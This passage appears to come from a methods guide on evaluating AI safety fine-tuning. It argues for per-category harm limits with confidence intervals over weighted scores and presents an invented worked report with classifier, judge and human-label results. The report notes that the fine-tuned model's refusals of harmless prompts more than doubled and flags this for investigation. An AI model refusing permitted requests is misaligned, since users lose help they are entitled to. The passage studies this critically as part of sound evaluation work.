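The case for a weighted score is that every choice between the models involves a trade-off, and the weight makes that trade-off explicit. A limit of 2%, for example, would accept a model with a harm rate of 1.9% and reject one with a rate of 2.1%, although no test of ordinary size could tell them apart. A model would also gain nothing by reducing its harm rate from 1.9% to 0.1%. The choice of limit may also be as arbitrary as the choice of weight.

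A combined score requires an exchange rate between harm and wins, and no natural one exists. Replacing the reference model can change which of two models scores better, even if both give the same answers as before. Judge bias also affects the score. With $k=4$, a 6-point gain in win rate that comes from the judge's preference for longer answers offsets a 1.5-point increase in harm. With a limit on harm instead, that bias could still affect the choice among acceptable models, but it could not make a dangerous model acceptable.

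Ulurmak and Kurban oppose combining different kinds of safety evidence into one score. This is a strong argument for reporting classifier scores and win rates separately, though readers can still combine them using their own weights.

A limit seems the better rule for severe harms, such as instructions for making weapons, because few people would accept more of them in exchange for better writing. The limit should apply to each category of harm separately, so that a large improvement in one cannot hide a failure in another. A weight is reasonable for milder faults such as rudeness.

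The upper end of the harm rate's confidence interval, not just the estimate, should be below the limit. A model with 1 harmful answer in 200 has an estimated harm rate of 0.5%, but its interval reaches 2.8%, so it has not yet met a limit of 2%. This rule will sometimes reject a safe model after a small test, but its developers can then run a larger one. A rule that used only the estimate would give developers a reason to run small tests.

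### A worked report

Readers also need to know in detail how the researchers produced and scored the answers. Beyer and colleagues attacked the same Llama model with the same method, changing only details such as the chat template and the numerical precision of the weights. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85% among reasonable set-ups.

Identifying a judge requires its prompt as well as its name and version, because the prompt can affect its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the example verdicts in the prompt of a judge that accepted or rejected answers. When most of the examples were acceptances, measured accuracy on one benchmark rose by 26.8 points, although the answers were the same.

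The following report is for an invented intervention. A team has fine-tuned a chat model to refuse harmful requests and wants to claim that the model is now less harmful and equally useful. Before testing, the team set a minimum win rate of 45% and harm limits of 3% for fraud, 3% for weapons and 5% for harassment.

| Set-up | Details |
|---|---|
| Baseline and reference model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
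| Intervention | Fine-tuning on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals written by people, and 5,000 ordinary requests |
| Generation | Standard chat template, no system prompt, 16-bit weights, temperature 0.7, one answer per prompt |
| Test prompts | 3,000 harmful and 3,000 ordinary requests, all new to the model and the same for both versions |
| Classifier | Llama-Guard-3-8B with its standard prompt |
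| Judge | deepseek-v4-flash-0731, both answer orders, no example verdicts, full prompt in an appendix |
| Human labels | Both models' answers to 600 random prompts from each test; two labellers per answer, with a third to settle disagreements; Cohen's kappa 0.71 |

The harm rates below come from PPI++, and brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Result | Baseline | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier, other 2,400 answers | 324 (13.5%) | 108 (4.5%) |
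| Flagged by the classifier, 600 labelled answers | 78 (13.0%) | 24 (4.0%) |
| Harmful according to people, same 600 answers | 72 (12.0%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| Classifier's sensitivity | 66 of 72 (92%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Classifier's specificity | 516 of 528 (98%) | 573 of 588 (97%) |
| Corrected harm rate | 12.3% (10.7 to 14.0) | 2.1% (1.2 to 3.1) |
| Refusals of 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts | 3.1% | 6.4% |

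| Direct comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall in harm on the 600 labelled prompts | 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.5) |
| Judge's wins, ties and losses for the fine-tuned model | 1,080, 954 and 966 |
| Judge's win rate | 51.9% (50.4 to 53.4) |
| Judge's win rate with length control | 50.8% |
| People's wins, ties and losses on 600 pairs | 210, 174 and 216 |
| Judge's win rate on the same 600 pairs | 51.5%; correlation with people's verdicts 0.50 |
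| Corrected win rate | 49.7% (46.7 to 52.7) |
| Rise in over-refusal | 3.3 points (2.0 to 4.6) |

| Category | Flagged, of 1,000 | Harmful according to people, of 200 | Interval after fine-tuning | Limit | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 160 → 14 | 30 → 1 | 0.0% to 2.8% | 3% | Yes |
| Weapons | 70 → 48 | 12 → 1 | 0.0% to 2.8% | 3% | Yes |
| Harassment | 172 → 70 | 30 → 10 | 2.4% to 9.0% | 5% | No |

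The results support the claim of less harm. They also support equal usefulness on ordinary requests, because the corrected interval stays above 45%. The judge's own interval excludes 50%, so the team could have claimed an improvement from it alone, but the human votes do not support that claim.

The weapons category would look like a near failure from the classifier alone, since flagged answers fell only from 70 to 48. But people found just one harmful answer in a sample of 200, and most of the other flagged answers in that sample were refusals that explained the danger. The harassment result is a real problem because the estimate of 5% is already at the limit. Labelling more answers would probably not be enough, and the team would have to improve the training data for that category. It should also look into refusals of harmless requests, which more than doubled without visibly lowering the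 win rate.
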